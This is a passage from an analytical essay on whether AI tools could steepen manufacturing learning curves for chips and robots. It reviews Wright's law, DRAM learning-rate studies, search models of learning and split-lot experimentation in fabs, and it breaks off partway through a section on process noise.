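# Can AI Raise Learning Rates in Chip and Robot Manufacturing?

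## What a learning rate is, and what it has been for chips and robots

The cost of making a product tends to fall as its makers gain experience. In many industries, each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of the next unit drops by roughly the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate. This pattern is called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who published a study in 1936 of how the cost of building aircraft changed as factories built more of them. Managers have since used it to plan, and governments have used it to forecast what new energy technologies will cost.

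Much of the experience behind a learning rate consists of engineers running a process, finding out what went wrong, changing a setting and running it again. Engineers now use machine learning and computer simulation for parts of this work, and have recently begun using AI systems that choose the next experiment. If computation can supply knowledge that manufacturers used to gain only by making things, cost could fall faster with each unit produced than it has in the past. Judging whether it does requires a historical baseline, and the record is fairly good for chips but poor for robots.

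### Wright's law

As a formula, Wright's law is

cost = c₀·Q^(−α)

where Q is cumulative production (all units made so far, as distinct from units made per year), c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and α is the learning exponent. Doubling Q multiplies cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−α). Some authors report the factor 2^(−α) itself and call it the progress ratio. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value, which means that the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th.

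A progress ratio of 0.8 is a learning rate of 20% and corresponds to α = 0.322. At that rate, halving the cost takes 1/α, or about 3.1, doublings of cumulative production. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. Each further 20% reduction takes more units than the last because cumulative production must double again. A factory that has made a thousand units needs another thousand, but after a million units it needs another million.

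Wright's law is an observed pattern with exceptions. A workshop summary from the National Academies mentions the Lockheed Tristar airliner and American and French nuclear reactors as cases where cost rose with experience. Still, the law has done well as a forecasting rule. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, fitting each formula to the early part of each series and scoring its forecasts against what happened afterwards. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

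### How a fab makes chips, and why yield matters so much

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines build up the circuits layer by layer. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a film of insulator, metal or another material. A second coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and projects the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, a step called lithography. A third etches away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines implant impurities that set the silicon's electrical behaviour, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of these steps over several months before testers can check the finished chips. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual chips.

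Many of those chips do not work. A dust particle may break a wire, a film may come out slightly too thick, or one layer may be out of line with the layer below. Small losses at each step compound. If 99.9% of chips survive each of 500 steps, about 61% survive to the end, but if 99.5% survive each step, only 8% do. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Processing a wafer costs nearly the same whatever its yield, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $200 at a yield of 10% and about $22 at 90%.

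The ramp is the period in which a new process climbs from low yield and volume to high yield and volume. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a chip's early output could be defective and that the failure rate could later drop below 10%. That rise in yield alone cuts the cost of a working chip about ninefold, as much as ten doublings of output do at a 20% learning rate. The paper also cites an OECD estimate that roughly 80% of the cost of making 64K memory chips in 1982 came from yield factors, and another study's estimate that yields on the previous generation, 16K chips, started at about 2% in 1978. These numbers are old, and a modern process may start its ramp at a different yield, but the cost of a working chip is still the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it.

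Savings from better yield are also limited. A fab where 90% of chips work can cut its cost per working chip by at most a tenth by improving yield. Any large saving after that has to come from faster machines, cheaper materials, or a new generation of chip that packs more onto each wafer.

### Memory chips: about 20%, with a wide spread

For years the standard learning rate for semiconductors was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it through a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study, which compared average prices with total output for all integrated circuits between 1964 and 1975. The comparison combined different products, did not control for other factors, and probably left out production in Japan and Europe.

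Their own data were much better. They used quarterly prices and shipments by 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) from 1974 to 1992. They had no cost data, the usual problem in this literature. Price is a poor substitute because the first firm to sell a new chip has a monopoly and its margin shrinks as rivals arrive, so price can fall even when cost does not. Irwin and Klenow therefore inferred each firm's cost from the market price, the firm's market share and an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price, assuming that the firms competed by choosing how much to produce.

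The average learning rate was 20%. Rates for individual chips ranged from 10% to 27%, counting two versions of the 16K chip separately, and a simple regression of price on world output gave a similar 16% to 24%. But the estimates for single generations depend heavily on the model. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, to let cost also fall over time regardless of output, the average fell only to 18%, while the rate for the 1M chip fell to 1.3% and the rate for the 4M chip rose to 31.5%. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects once it allowed for firms making several products at once, and larger ones early in a chip's life. Twenty percent is therefore a fair central figure, though perhaps somewhat high.

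An extra unit of a firm's own output lowered its cost about three times as much as an extra unit made by another firm. Other firms' output still contributed more in total, because the rest of the world usually made more than three times what any one firm did. An estimate of the learning rate therefore depends partly on whose output is counted in Q. Experience also carried over poorly from one generation of chip to the next, making an economically meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. The 20% thus applies within a single generation, and a firm starts on a new curve with the next one.

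### Other hardware, and the weak figures for robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast AI-run robot factories might multiply, uses data from Nagy and colleagues to tabulate how many times output must double before cost halves. For hardware, it takes 1 to 2.5 doublings, which converts to learning rates of 24% to 50%. These rates are higher than the DRAM estimates, probably at least partly because they use different units of output. Transistor prices tracked over decades include the gain from moving to each new generation of chip, while Irwin and Klenow measured the gain within each generation.

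| Product | Doublings of output to halve cost | Learning rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, within a generation | 2.2–6.4 (average about 3) | 10–27% (average 20%) | Irwin and Klenow |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Nagy and colleagues, via Forethought |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Nagy and colleagues, via Forethought |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Nagy and colleagues, via Forethought |
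| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest, via Forethought |

The robot row is much less reliable than the others. The number comes from ARK Invest, an investment manager, which did not provide the raw data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy experience curve for robots. Robots are also less uniform than chips. A 64K memory chip was nearly the same product whoever sold it, whereas Forethought puts the cost of a humanoid robot anywhere between $30,000 and $150,000, and fewer than 100,000 had been built when it wrote. The uncertainty about the learning rate has a large effect on projected costs over a long expansion. After ten doublings, a 50% rate leaves 0.1% of the starting cost and a 20% rate leaves 11%, about a hundred times as much. Until someone publishes prices and volumes for a robot of fixed capability, it is sensible to assume that the learning rate for robots lies at some unknown point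 in the range for other hardware and complex machines.

Forethought's table has one more entry, for Moore's law, which it puts at 0.2 doublings of output per halving of cost. Taken literally, that means α = 5 and a learning rate of 97%, so that chips would lose nearly all their cost with every doubling. The figure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measured something else. They asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady pace. In their model,

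growth rate of A = (constant × A^(−β)) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, and the term in parentheses is research productivity. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. For chips, A is the density of transistors. It grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, and 7/35 gives Bloom and colleagues their β of 0.2. In practical terms, the industry needed about 15% more research effort (2^0.2 = 1.15) for every doubling of density in order to keep up the same pace.

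That calculation uses neither the number of chips made nor the cost of a chip, so the 0.2 is not comparable to the learning rates above. The same is true of Forethought's entries for agriculture and the whole economy, which come from the same source. The error matters little for Forethought's own argument, which treats Moore's law as an outlier and works with a range of one to five doublings, but it would seriously distort a forecast that took 0.2 as the historical norm for chips.

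### What the historical rate already contains

A 20% learning rate may already include gains from research or computing, as well as from production experience. Output, time and research all rise together, so a curve fitted to output alone includes the effects of all three. Nordhaus (2009) shows the problem with simple algebra in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. Suppose output grows at a rate g per year, the true learning exponent is b, and everything else (research, larger factories, inventions from outside the industry) lowers cost by h per year. Cost then falls by h + b·g per year. An analyst who attributes the whole fall to output will divide by g and report an exponent of b + h/g, which is too high whenever h is positive.

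If, for example, output grows by 30% a year and other sources cut cost by 3.7% a year, a true exponent of 0.2 (a learning rate of 13%) will appear in the data as 0.32 (a learning rate of 20%). Falling prices also increase output by raising demand.

More data of the same kind cannot show whether costs fall with time or with cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 technologies, and when output grows exponentially, a cost that falls steadily with time also falls steadily with output. Separating the two effects requires industries whose output grew unevenly, and their database had too few. A formula based on annual output alone forecast costs worse at short horizons but not dramatically worse overall, which suggests that part of what looks like learning is economies of scale from bigger plants.

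The measured learning rate for chips certainly includes gains from research. Irwin and Klenow had no data on what firms spent on research after production of a chip began, so their 20% learning rate includes any savings from that research. It also includes savings from the statistical software and process simulators that fabs already used at the time. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry kept up its historical pace by continually adding research effort, so AI that only supplies the next increase in effort would maintain the old rate without raising it.

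### Three forms of the question

The claim that AI could raise learning rates can mean any of three things, and the formula shows how they differ.

AI might lower the starting cost. Better simulation could let a fab begin its ramp with a more mature process, or a robot maker begin with a design that needs fewer parts. In the formula, c₀ falls and α stays the same. This is a one-time shift. If c₀ halves, the product costs half as much at every later point on the curve, but each doubling of output still cuts the cost by 20%.

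AI might also let engineers learn more from each wafer or assembled robot. If they learn k times as much per unit as before, cost becomes c₀·(kQ)^(−α), which is the same as multiplying c₀ by k^(−α). A constant gain in learning per unit is therefore also a one-time shift in cost. With α = 0.322, a tenfold gain cuts cost by a little over half. The firm reaches any given cost with a tenth of the output, which is very valuable during a ramp, but the slope of the cost curve changes only if k keeps growing as output grows.

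Finally, AI might make the curve permanently steeper by raising α. This is by far the strongest claim. At a 30% learning rate, ten doublings of cumulative output reduce cost to 2.8% of its starting level, compared with 11% at a 20% rate. After twenty doublings, the product costs about one-fourteenth as much as it would have at 20%. In chips, product cycles last three to five years according to Irwin and Klenow, and little experience carries over from one generation to the next, so the higher rate would have to recur in each new generation.

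In the short run the three are hard to tell apart. Suppose a factory with a 20% learning rate adopts AI tools that halve its cost and do nothing more, while its cumulative output doubles twice. Cost falls to 32% of its starting level over those two doublings, so a curve fitted to that period gives a learning rate of 43%. The rate then drops back to 20%. Only data from several doublings after the tools are in place can show whether the slope has changed.

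## Why cost falls with output, and when computation would change the rate

Wright's law describes cost falling as a power of output, but it doesn't explain why this happens or what sets the exponent. Whether AI could steepen the curve depends on both. The most developed explanation treats learning as a search, in which making things gives a producer chances to try small changes, and it keeps the ones that lower cost. The evidence for this is thin, and other mechanisms can produce the same curve. But this explanation is simple enough to show which improvements in the search would move the curve down once and which would change its slope.

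### Drawing variants and keeping the cheapest

The basic model comes from Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). A producer searches at random among a fixed population of possible ways to make a product. Each trial draws one variant, such as a different temperature or order of steps, and the producer adopts it only if it is cheaper than the current method.

To derive the power law, we scale all costs so that the worst variant costs 1 and the best conceivable one costs 0. We then assume that the chance of a random variant costing less than c is c^γ, at least when c is small. A larger γ means that good variants are rarer. One variant in ten costs less than 0.1 when γ = 1, but only one in a thousand does when γ = 3.

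After n trials, the producer should have seen about n·c^γ variants cheaper than c. The cheapest variant so far will lie near the cost at which that expected number equals one:

n·c^γ = 1, so c = n^(−1/γ)

This is Wright's law with trials in place of units and a learning exponent of α = 1/γ. With γ = 3, the cheapest variant costs about 0.5 after 8 trials, 0.25 after 64 and 0.125 after 512. Cost halves each time the total number of trials grows eightfold and falls by 21% each time it doubles, which is close to the rate for memory chips.

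When a producer's current cost is c, the next trial lowers it with probability c^γ. With γ = 3, a successful trial cuts cost by a quarter on average, whatever the current cost. After a cut of that size, the next success takes about 2.4 times as long. Cost therefore falls by similar proportions at ever longer intervals, which on average gives the same power law.

Muth's theory also explains why improvement starts more slowly than the later power-law trend would suggest, proceeds irregularly, and eventually stops. In the exact solution for γ = 1, expected cost after n trials is 1/(n + 1), so going from one trial to two cuts cost by a third, while much later each doubling cuts it by nearly half. Improvement stops once the producer finds the cheapest variant in a fixed population, a limit that the formula c = n^(−1/γ) omits.

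### Parts that must change together

Real products have many parts, and changing one often forces changes in others. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald et al., 2000) extended the search to a whole "recipe", meaning a complete description of the engineering process. Its simulations reproduced observed learning curves with the right parameters. That is a modest success, since a model with several adjustable parameters can often match a smooth curve.

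McNerney and colleagues (2011) simplified the recipe model enough to solve it. In their model, a product has parts (or a process has steps), each with its own cost. A trial changes one part and d − 1 others with it, drawing a new random cost for each of the d parts. The producer accepts the whole set of new costs only if it lowers the total.

This makes success rarer. For the total cost of d parts to fall below some small value C, all d new costs have to be small at once. Each is small enough with a probability of roughly C^γ, so the chance that they all are is roughly C^γ multiplied by itself d times, or C^(γd). The search then behaves like Muth's with γd in place of γ:

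α = 1/(γ·d)

If γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% when parts are independent (d = 1), 29% when parts change in pairs, 21% when they change in threes and 16% in fours. The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts, so a product with more parts eventually improves at the same rate, though it takes longer to get past its slow start.

In most products, some parts are more entangled than others. Any trial that changes a part can make it cheaper, so how fast its cost falls depends on the smallest cluster of parts it belongs to. In the long run, how fast the whole product's cost falls depends on the part whose smallest cluster is largest. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that cluster the design complexity, d*, and the general formula is α = 1/(γ·d*). One of their simulated products had seven parts, of which the slowest to improve could change only in a cluster of four and the next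 slowest in a cluster of two. The slowest part came to make up most of the product's cost. Its cost stayed flat for long stretches and then fell sharply, and the cost of the whole product followed the same pattern.

### How well the search model has held up

McNerney and colleagues tested their formula only against simulations of their own model. They simulated products with 10 and 30 parts and cluster sizes of one and four, and ran three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. The formula predicted the long-run slopes correctly but put the level of cost somewhat too high. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't test whether factories learn this way.

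They proposed a test based on design structure matrices, which are grids that engineers sometimes draw up to record which parts of a product affect which others. A researcher could compute d* from the matrices of many products and check whether a higher d* goes with a lower α. But nobody can measure γ separately, so the researcher has to assume that it averages out across products. Nobody counts trials either, so the researcher has to use a substitute such as output, research spending or time.

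In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) looked for matrices but found only one for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they turned to patents. After reading 60 patents, they chose six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that tend to signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. They counted those words in about 100 heavily cited patents for each of 27 technologies. Technologies whose patents used the words less often had improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count.

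This supports the direction of the prediction, but it is a loose test. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee measured improvement per year, so their result is not direct evidence about the learning exponent, which describes how cost changes with each doubling of output. The word count is also an odd measure of complexity, since elaborate machines such as CT and MRI scanners were among the technologies with the fewest conflict words, and flywheels were among those with the most.

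Basnet and Magee also summarise an engineering argument from Daniel Whitney. Circuit designers can make one part of a chip barely affect the next because the signals carry very little power. Machines that move large amounts of power can't be designed this way, because their parts must be matched to one another to be efficient, they produce side effects such as heat, and weight limits push designers to make one part do several jobs. If this is right, a robot has a higher d* than a circuit and should get cheaper more slowly for the same number of trials. For chips, however, the argument concerns circuit design. The steps that make a circuit in the fab affect one another a great deal, since an uneven film at one layer can spoil the lithography of the next.

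The model's largest omission is knowledge. Its producer tries changes at random, without using physics or the results of earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and that searching in small steps from the current design could change the model's predictions. The model also keeps the connections between components fixed, although many improvements consist of redesigning them.

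In a related model, remembering more past trials steepens the learning curve only up to a point. In that model, from *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), each new attempt either reuses the best version of a component from the last several attempts or draws a new one. If the memory is too short, there is no lasting improvement. Once it passes a small threshold, the curve's exponent reaches its full value, and remembering every earlier attempt does not raise it further. The data came from grant applications, start-ups and terrorist attacks, which are very different from factory production. Still, if a fab already keeps good records, the model gives little reason to expect that AI with perfect recall of them would change the slope.

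A power law can also arise without a factory searching for cheaper variants. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives one from a learner that meets situations at random and, in the simplest case, masters each one the first time it occurs. In a factory the situations could be faults. If all faults are equally common, the share of units that hit an unfamiliar fault falls exponentially, and the factory soon has little left to learn. If a few faults are common and a great many are rare, the share falls as a power law, because the factory has to make more and more units to encounter each new fault.

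The exponent depends on how steeply fault frequency declines from the most common fault to the rarest. Suppose the kth most common fault occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + a)). The share of units that hit an unfamiliar fault then falls as n^(−a/(1 + a)) after n units. With a = 0.5 the exponent is one-third, the same as for a search with γ = 3. A cost curve with a 21% learning rate therefore cannot show whether a factory is searching for cheaper methods or working through a long list of faults. Novikov concludes more generally that the shape of a learning curve reveals little about what happens inside the learner.

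### When more trials shift the curve, and when they steepen it

In the search model cost depends on trials, and output matters because it supplies them. Let N be the cumulative number of trials. Then

cost = c₀·N^(−α)

If each unit made yields one trial, the number of trials N equals cumulative output Q, and cost follows Wright's law. AI could raise N above Q by letting engineers learn more from each unit or run some trials on a computer.

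A tool that permanently multiplies the number of trials each unit yields by k produces the one-time shift described in the previous section. The shift takes several doublings of cumulative output to complete, because the gain applies only to units made after the tool arrives. During those doublings, the curve looks much steeper than it is.

In the table's illustrative case, a factory with an underlying learning rate of 20% has made Q₀ units with one trial each when an AI tool raises the number of trials per unit to ten. Units and trials are shown as multiples of Q₀, and the starting cost is set to 100.

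| Cumulative units | Cumulative trials | Cost without the tool | Cost with the tool | Apparent learning rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 11 | 80 | 46 | 54% |
| 4 | 31 | 64 | 33 | 28% |
| 8 | 71 | 51 | 25 | 23% |
| 16 | 151 | 41 | 20 | 22% |
| 32 | 311 | 33 | 16 | 21% |

A curve fitted to the first three doublings would give a learning rate of 37%. But only the speed of the search has changed, and by the fifth doubling the rate is nearly back to 20%.

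The learning rate stays higher only if the number of trials per unit keeps rising. If trials per unit grow as Q^δ, cumulative trials grow as Q^(1 + δ) and cost falls as Q^(−α(1 + δ)), so the learning exponent rises from α to α(1 + δ). The next table, also illustrative, starts from a 20% learning rate and shows how fast trials per unit would have to grow to sustain a higher one.

| Lasting learning rate | Exponent needed | Growth in trials per unit for each tenfold rise in output | Growth after ten doublings of output |
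|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.42 | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| 30% | 0.51 | 4 times | 63 times |
| 40% | 0.74 | 19 times | 7,600 times |
| 50% | 1.00 | 130 times | 2.2 million times |

How hard it is to raise trials per unit fourfold depends on how fast output is growing. If output rises by 30% a year, a tenfold rise takes about nine years, and trials per unit need to grow by only 17% a year to sustain a 30% learning rate. That does not seem out of reach if the trials are simulations and computing keeps getting cheaper. But if output grows tenfold every two years, trials per unit have to double every year. In both cases, each added trial has to be as informative as the existing ones. For simulations, that depends on how closely they reproduce real production conditions.

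Once most trials come from computers, the learning rate becomes a poor guide to how much cost would fall if the factory built more. Suppose that trials grow by 50% a year whatever the factory does, while output grows by 10% a year. With α = 0.322, cost falls by about 12% a year, and an analyst who plotted cost against output would find a learning rate of 61%. But if the factory then doubled its output with no extra trials, cost would hardly move. The measured rate is that high almost entirely because output grows slowly.

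AI could also change the slope by changing the search itself, through γ or d*. McNerney and colleagues note that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are at generating improvements, so better inventors could lower it. But better suggestions do not necessarily lower γ. Suppose an AI system screens out bad ideas before anyone tries them, making each physical trial ten times as likely to succeed. If that factor stays at ten as the product improves, the effect is the same as running ten times as many trials, which shifts the cost curve down once without changing its slope.

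To lower γ, an AI system's advantage has to grow as cost falls. The chance of beating a cost of c is c³ when γ = 3 and c² when γ = 2, so a search with γ = 2 is 1/c times as likely to succeed. That makes it twice as likely when cost has halved and a hundred times as likely when cost has fallen to a hundredth. Lowering γ from 3 to 2 raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%. An AI system might achieve this if its understanding of the underlying physics kept improving as the process improved. A system that learned mainly from past data would be less likely to, because those data contain the least information about the rare variants that beat everything tried so far.

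Evenson and Kislev (1976) draw a similar distinction in an older model, *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*. They treat applied research as a search within a given distribution of possibilities, and basic research as work that shifts the distribution. If the amounts of both stay constant, the pace of technical change depends on the progress of basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind it. On this view, using AI to run more process experiments would narrow the lag once, but costs would keep falling faster only if AI sped up the underlying science.

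Lowering d* has the same effect on the exponent. If γ = 1 and the worst cluster shrinks from three parts to two, the learning rate rises from 21% to 29%. A design tool could lower d* by finding layouts in which parts interfere less. But d* depends on the most entangled part, so a tool that simplified only the other parts would speed up progress for a while without changing the long-run slope.

Under Novikov's mechanism, engineers could also raise the learning rate by provoking faults on purpose, in a simulator or a test line. A factory that learns only from faults as they occur waits a long time for the rare ones. If engineers could provoke each fault, n trials would deal with the n most common faults instead of the much smaller number that turn up by chance. In the example with a = 0.5, the exponent would rise from one-third to one-half, and the learning rate from 21% to 29%. This is the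 most favourable case, because it assumes engineers know which faults exist before seeing them, while many of the faults that hold back a new process are ones nobody thought of.

All of this applies only to the part of cost that learning can reduce. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021), a review of learning curves for energy technologies, gives a version of the formula in which part of the cost never falls. If 80% of a product's initial cost follows a 20% learning rate and the other 20% is raw material at a constant price, the learning rate for the whole product begins at 16% and drops to 6% after ten doublings. By then a tenfold gain in trials per unit saves about a sixth of total cost, compared with about half if all of the cost could fall. The product's learning rate also drops when every part gets cheaper but some do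 so faster, because the slower parts come to make up more of the cost. In an analysis of hydrogen electrolysers described in the review, metal plates with a learning rate of 18% went from 51% of the cost of a cell to 24% after production had risen a thousandfold.

### The two-factor learning curve

The distinction between trials and units has a counterpart in the statistical literature. A two-factor learning curve gives production and research separate exponents:

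cost = c₀·Q^(−α)·R^(−ρ)

where R is cumulative research, usually measured by spending, and ρ is the research exponent. Doubling research while output stays the same cuts cost by 1 − 2^(−ρ). This is the formula one would want for asking how far computation can replace production experience, if AI counts as a form of research.

Most of the published estimates concern power generation, where governments have kept records of research spending. Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, studied the investment cost of wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. They defined R as a stock of knowledge that grows with public research spending after a two-year lag and loses 3% of its value each year. They found exponents of 0.08 for installed capacity and 0.19 for research, or cost reductions of 5.4% and 12.6% per doubling. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change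 Theory and Learning Curves*, used worldwide data on twelve technologies and included private as well as public research. The table below shows some of his results with those of Klaassen and colleagues. The fourth column gives Jamasb's learning rate when he left research out of the formula.

| Technology | Cost fall per doubling of capacity | Cost fall per doubling of research | Learning rate from capacity alone | Source |
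|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, three countries | 5.4% | 12.6% | | Klaassen and colleagues |
| Onshore wind, world | 13.1% | 26.8% | 15.7% | Jamasb |
| Offshore wind | 1.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% | Jamasb |
| Solar thermal power | 2.2% | 5.3% | 22.5% | Jamasb |
| Nuclear (light water) | 37.6% | 23.8% | 53.2% | Jamasb |
| Lignite | 5.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% | Jamasb |

In ten of Jamasb's thirteen cases (he split gas turbines into two periods), the learning rate for research is higher than the rate for capacity. The exceptions are nuclear power, lignite and conventional coal. By his estimates, learning rates calculated from capacity alone were always too high, by a factor of about ten for solar thermal power.

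The two estimates for onshore wind differ by a factor of two, but in both, one doubling of research lowers cost by as much as a little over two doublings of capacity. This gives some support to the idea that research can substitute for production. Jamasb concludes that it mostly cannot, but his measure does not show that substitution is difficult. It multiplies the ratio of the two exponents by megawatts installed and divides by research spending, so its value would change if he counted gigawatts instead.

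In this formula too, raising the level of research has a different effect from raising its growth rate. With the exponents that Klaassen and colleagues found, the learning rate is 17% when research and output double together. If research grows twice as fast as output, the rate is 27% for as long as research keeps growing that much faster. If a firm instead raises its annual research spending to a new level and holds it there, the stock of knowledge eventually stops growing, because old knowledge loses value as fast as new knowledge arrives, and the firm gets a one-time drop in cost.

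These numbers deserve caution. Research and output tend to grow together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on cost. Klaassen and colleagues report that when researchers fit the formula to a single series, they often find that research raises cost, which makes little sense. Klaassen's team got coefficients with the expected signs by pooling 34 observations from three countries. Jamasb switched to a simpler model wherever his preferred one gave insignificant coefficients or the wrong sign, so his results look reasonable partly because of how he chose them. His 37.6% for nuclear power is also hard to reconcile with the American and French reactors whose costs rose with experience. Klaassen and colleagues counted only public research, although private spending on wind research may have been about 75% higher than public spending, so they may have credited public research with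 gains that came from private research.

Lower costs also raise cumulative output, because a cheaper product sells more. Ignoring this effect can make the estimated learning rate too high, as in Nordhaus's algebra, or too low. *Bending the learning curve* proposes an estimation method that allows for the effect of cost on demand, and its results suggest revising the learning rate for solar panels upwards.

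The inability to separate the effects of research and production has mattered less for forecasting than one might think. Ouassou and colleagues point out that if research and output always move together, a curve fitted to output alone still predicts cost well, whichever of them caused the cost to fall. An AI system that ran thousands of simulated trials while a factory's output stayed flat would break that link, and the old learning rate would then be a poor guide. Such a case would also provide the kind of data that the wind and coal studies lacked, if firms recorded how many trials they ran as well as how many units they made.

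## How a chip factory learns: experiments, noise and waiting time

In the search model, cost depends on the number of trials, but a fab's ordinary production generates few useful ones. Engineers have to plan trials, set aside wafers for them, wait weeks for the results, and then decide whether a difference is real or due to chance. Each of these steps limits how much a fab learns from the wafers it makes, and computation can help with some steps much more than others.

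### Learning as engineering work

In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that chipmakers' learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Most earlier studies had treated learning as an automatic result of growing volume. When a fab introduced a new process, debugging it drew engineers away from the existing processes, and learning on those processes suffered. If volume alone drove learning, losing the engineers' attention should have mattered much less.

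They also found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers gained it, and the firm loses it when a new process moves from the development fab to the manufacturing fab. Firms introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development fab, kept it close to the manufacturing fab and put the same equipment in both.

Fabs need so much experimenting because engineers only partly understand the process. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, describe many of the steps as resting more on art and know-how than on science. A new chip often needs a new machine and a new recipe at once, neither well understood, and with hundreds of operations it takes a long time to find out which one is lowering the yield. Mowery made a similar point at the workshop recorded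 in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), where he discussed "Copy Exactly", the practice of reproducing a chipmaker's development line in each production fab down to small details. This makes sense when engineers have reached a working process by trial and error and can't be sure which details matter.

If learning is a kind of work, some firms should be better at it than others. In *Treating Progress Functions as a Managerial Opportunity*, Dutton and Thomas (1984) reviewed more than 200 studies of learning curves. They sorted the causes of progress by whether they came from inside or outside the firm, and by whether they arose from experience ("autonomous") or deliberate effort ("induced"). They concluded that the slope of the curve depends on how the firm behaves, not just on the technology.

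A benchmarking project at the University of California, Berkeley, found that fabs with similar equipment differed by factors of three to five on basic performance measures such as defect density. According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, the Berkeley researchers also found that fabs with the strictest process control tended to have higher yields than fabs that concentrated on removing dust and other particles. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, traced part of the gap between chipmakers to how much they invested in their workers' skills.

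Learning can vary just as much inside one company. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) uses data from a chipmaker that gave its output in arbitrary units to disguise the real figures. To raise yield by ten percentage points, the company needed under 10 of these units of output for some products and more than 200 for others. The reasons Bohn and Lapré give include better systems for running experiments, knowledge carried over from other products, and more resources for experiments at some times than at others.

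AI software that closed these gaps by bringing an average fab up to the standard of the best one might be worth a great deal, but the improvement would stop once the fab had caught up.

### A split-lot experiment, step by step

Suppose an engineer thinks that a slightly longer etch at one layer would leave fewer short circuits. The standard way to find out is a split-lot experiment. Wafers travel through a fab in batches, or lots, usually of 25. The engineer lets an ordinary production lot run normally until just before the etch, then gives 12 wafers the usual etch and 12 the longer one. Both groups go through all the remaining steps together. Testers then count the working chips on every wafer, and the engineer compares the two groups' averages.

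Using a single lot removes one large source of error. Lots differ from one another because machines drift, operators adjust them and chemicals vary. Two halves of the same lot share nearly all of these variations, so they affect both averages equally. Splitting the lot does not remove differences between wafers within it.

Engineers separate line yield, the share of wafers that survive processing, from die yield, the share of chips that work on the surviving wafers. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) found that average line yields ranged from below 80% to above 95% at the plants he studied. At one plant, an experiment had a 13% chance of losing so many wafers that the engineer would have to start again. Experimental lots also need special handling, which makes mistakes more likely. One of Bohn's informants estimated that fabs misprocessed up to a third of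 these lots.

Fabs accept this trouble because small gains are valuable. After a process's first year, most improvements raise yield by only 0.5% to 3%. But for a product that uses 500 wafers a week, or about 25,000 a year, one more percentage point of yield is worth about 250 wafers a year. At the prices Bohn used, that was $250,000 to $2.5 million a year for a single product.

### How noise hides a good change

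Process noise is variation between wafers or batches that hides the effect of a deliberate change. Bohn studied how often it leads engineers to the wrong conclusion. Chipmakers guard their yield data closely, but he obtained the die yield of every wafer in a series of ordinary production batches from five plants. Four belonged to one American company and the fifth to a foreign subcontractor. Two plants supplied data from more than one date.

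Real experiments differ too much to compare across plants, so Bohn simulated identical ones. He drew two random groups of 12 wafers from one actual batch, allowing repeats, then removed the wafers that had not survived and compared the average yields. The groups had been treated the same, so any gap was noise. Repeating this several hundred times for each plant showed how large a gap noise alone tends to produce. Bohn could then add an imaginary improvement of, say, 3% to one group and count how often noise would make the better recipe look worse.

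He assumed that the engineer adopts the new recipe whenever its average is higher. An engineer who tossed a coin would miss half of all improvements, so 50% is the worst possible score. The table gives results for some of the plants. Noise is the standard deviation of the logarithm of yield within a batch. A value of 0.2 means wafers typically differ from the batch average by about a fifth of that average.

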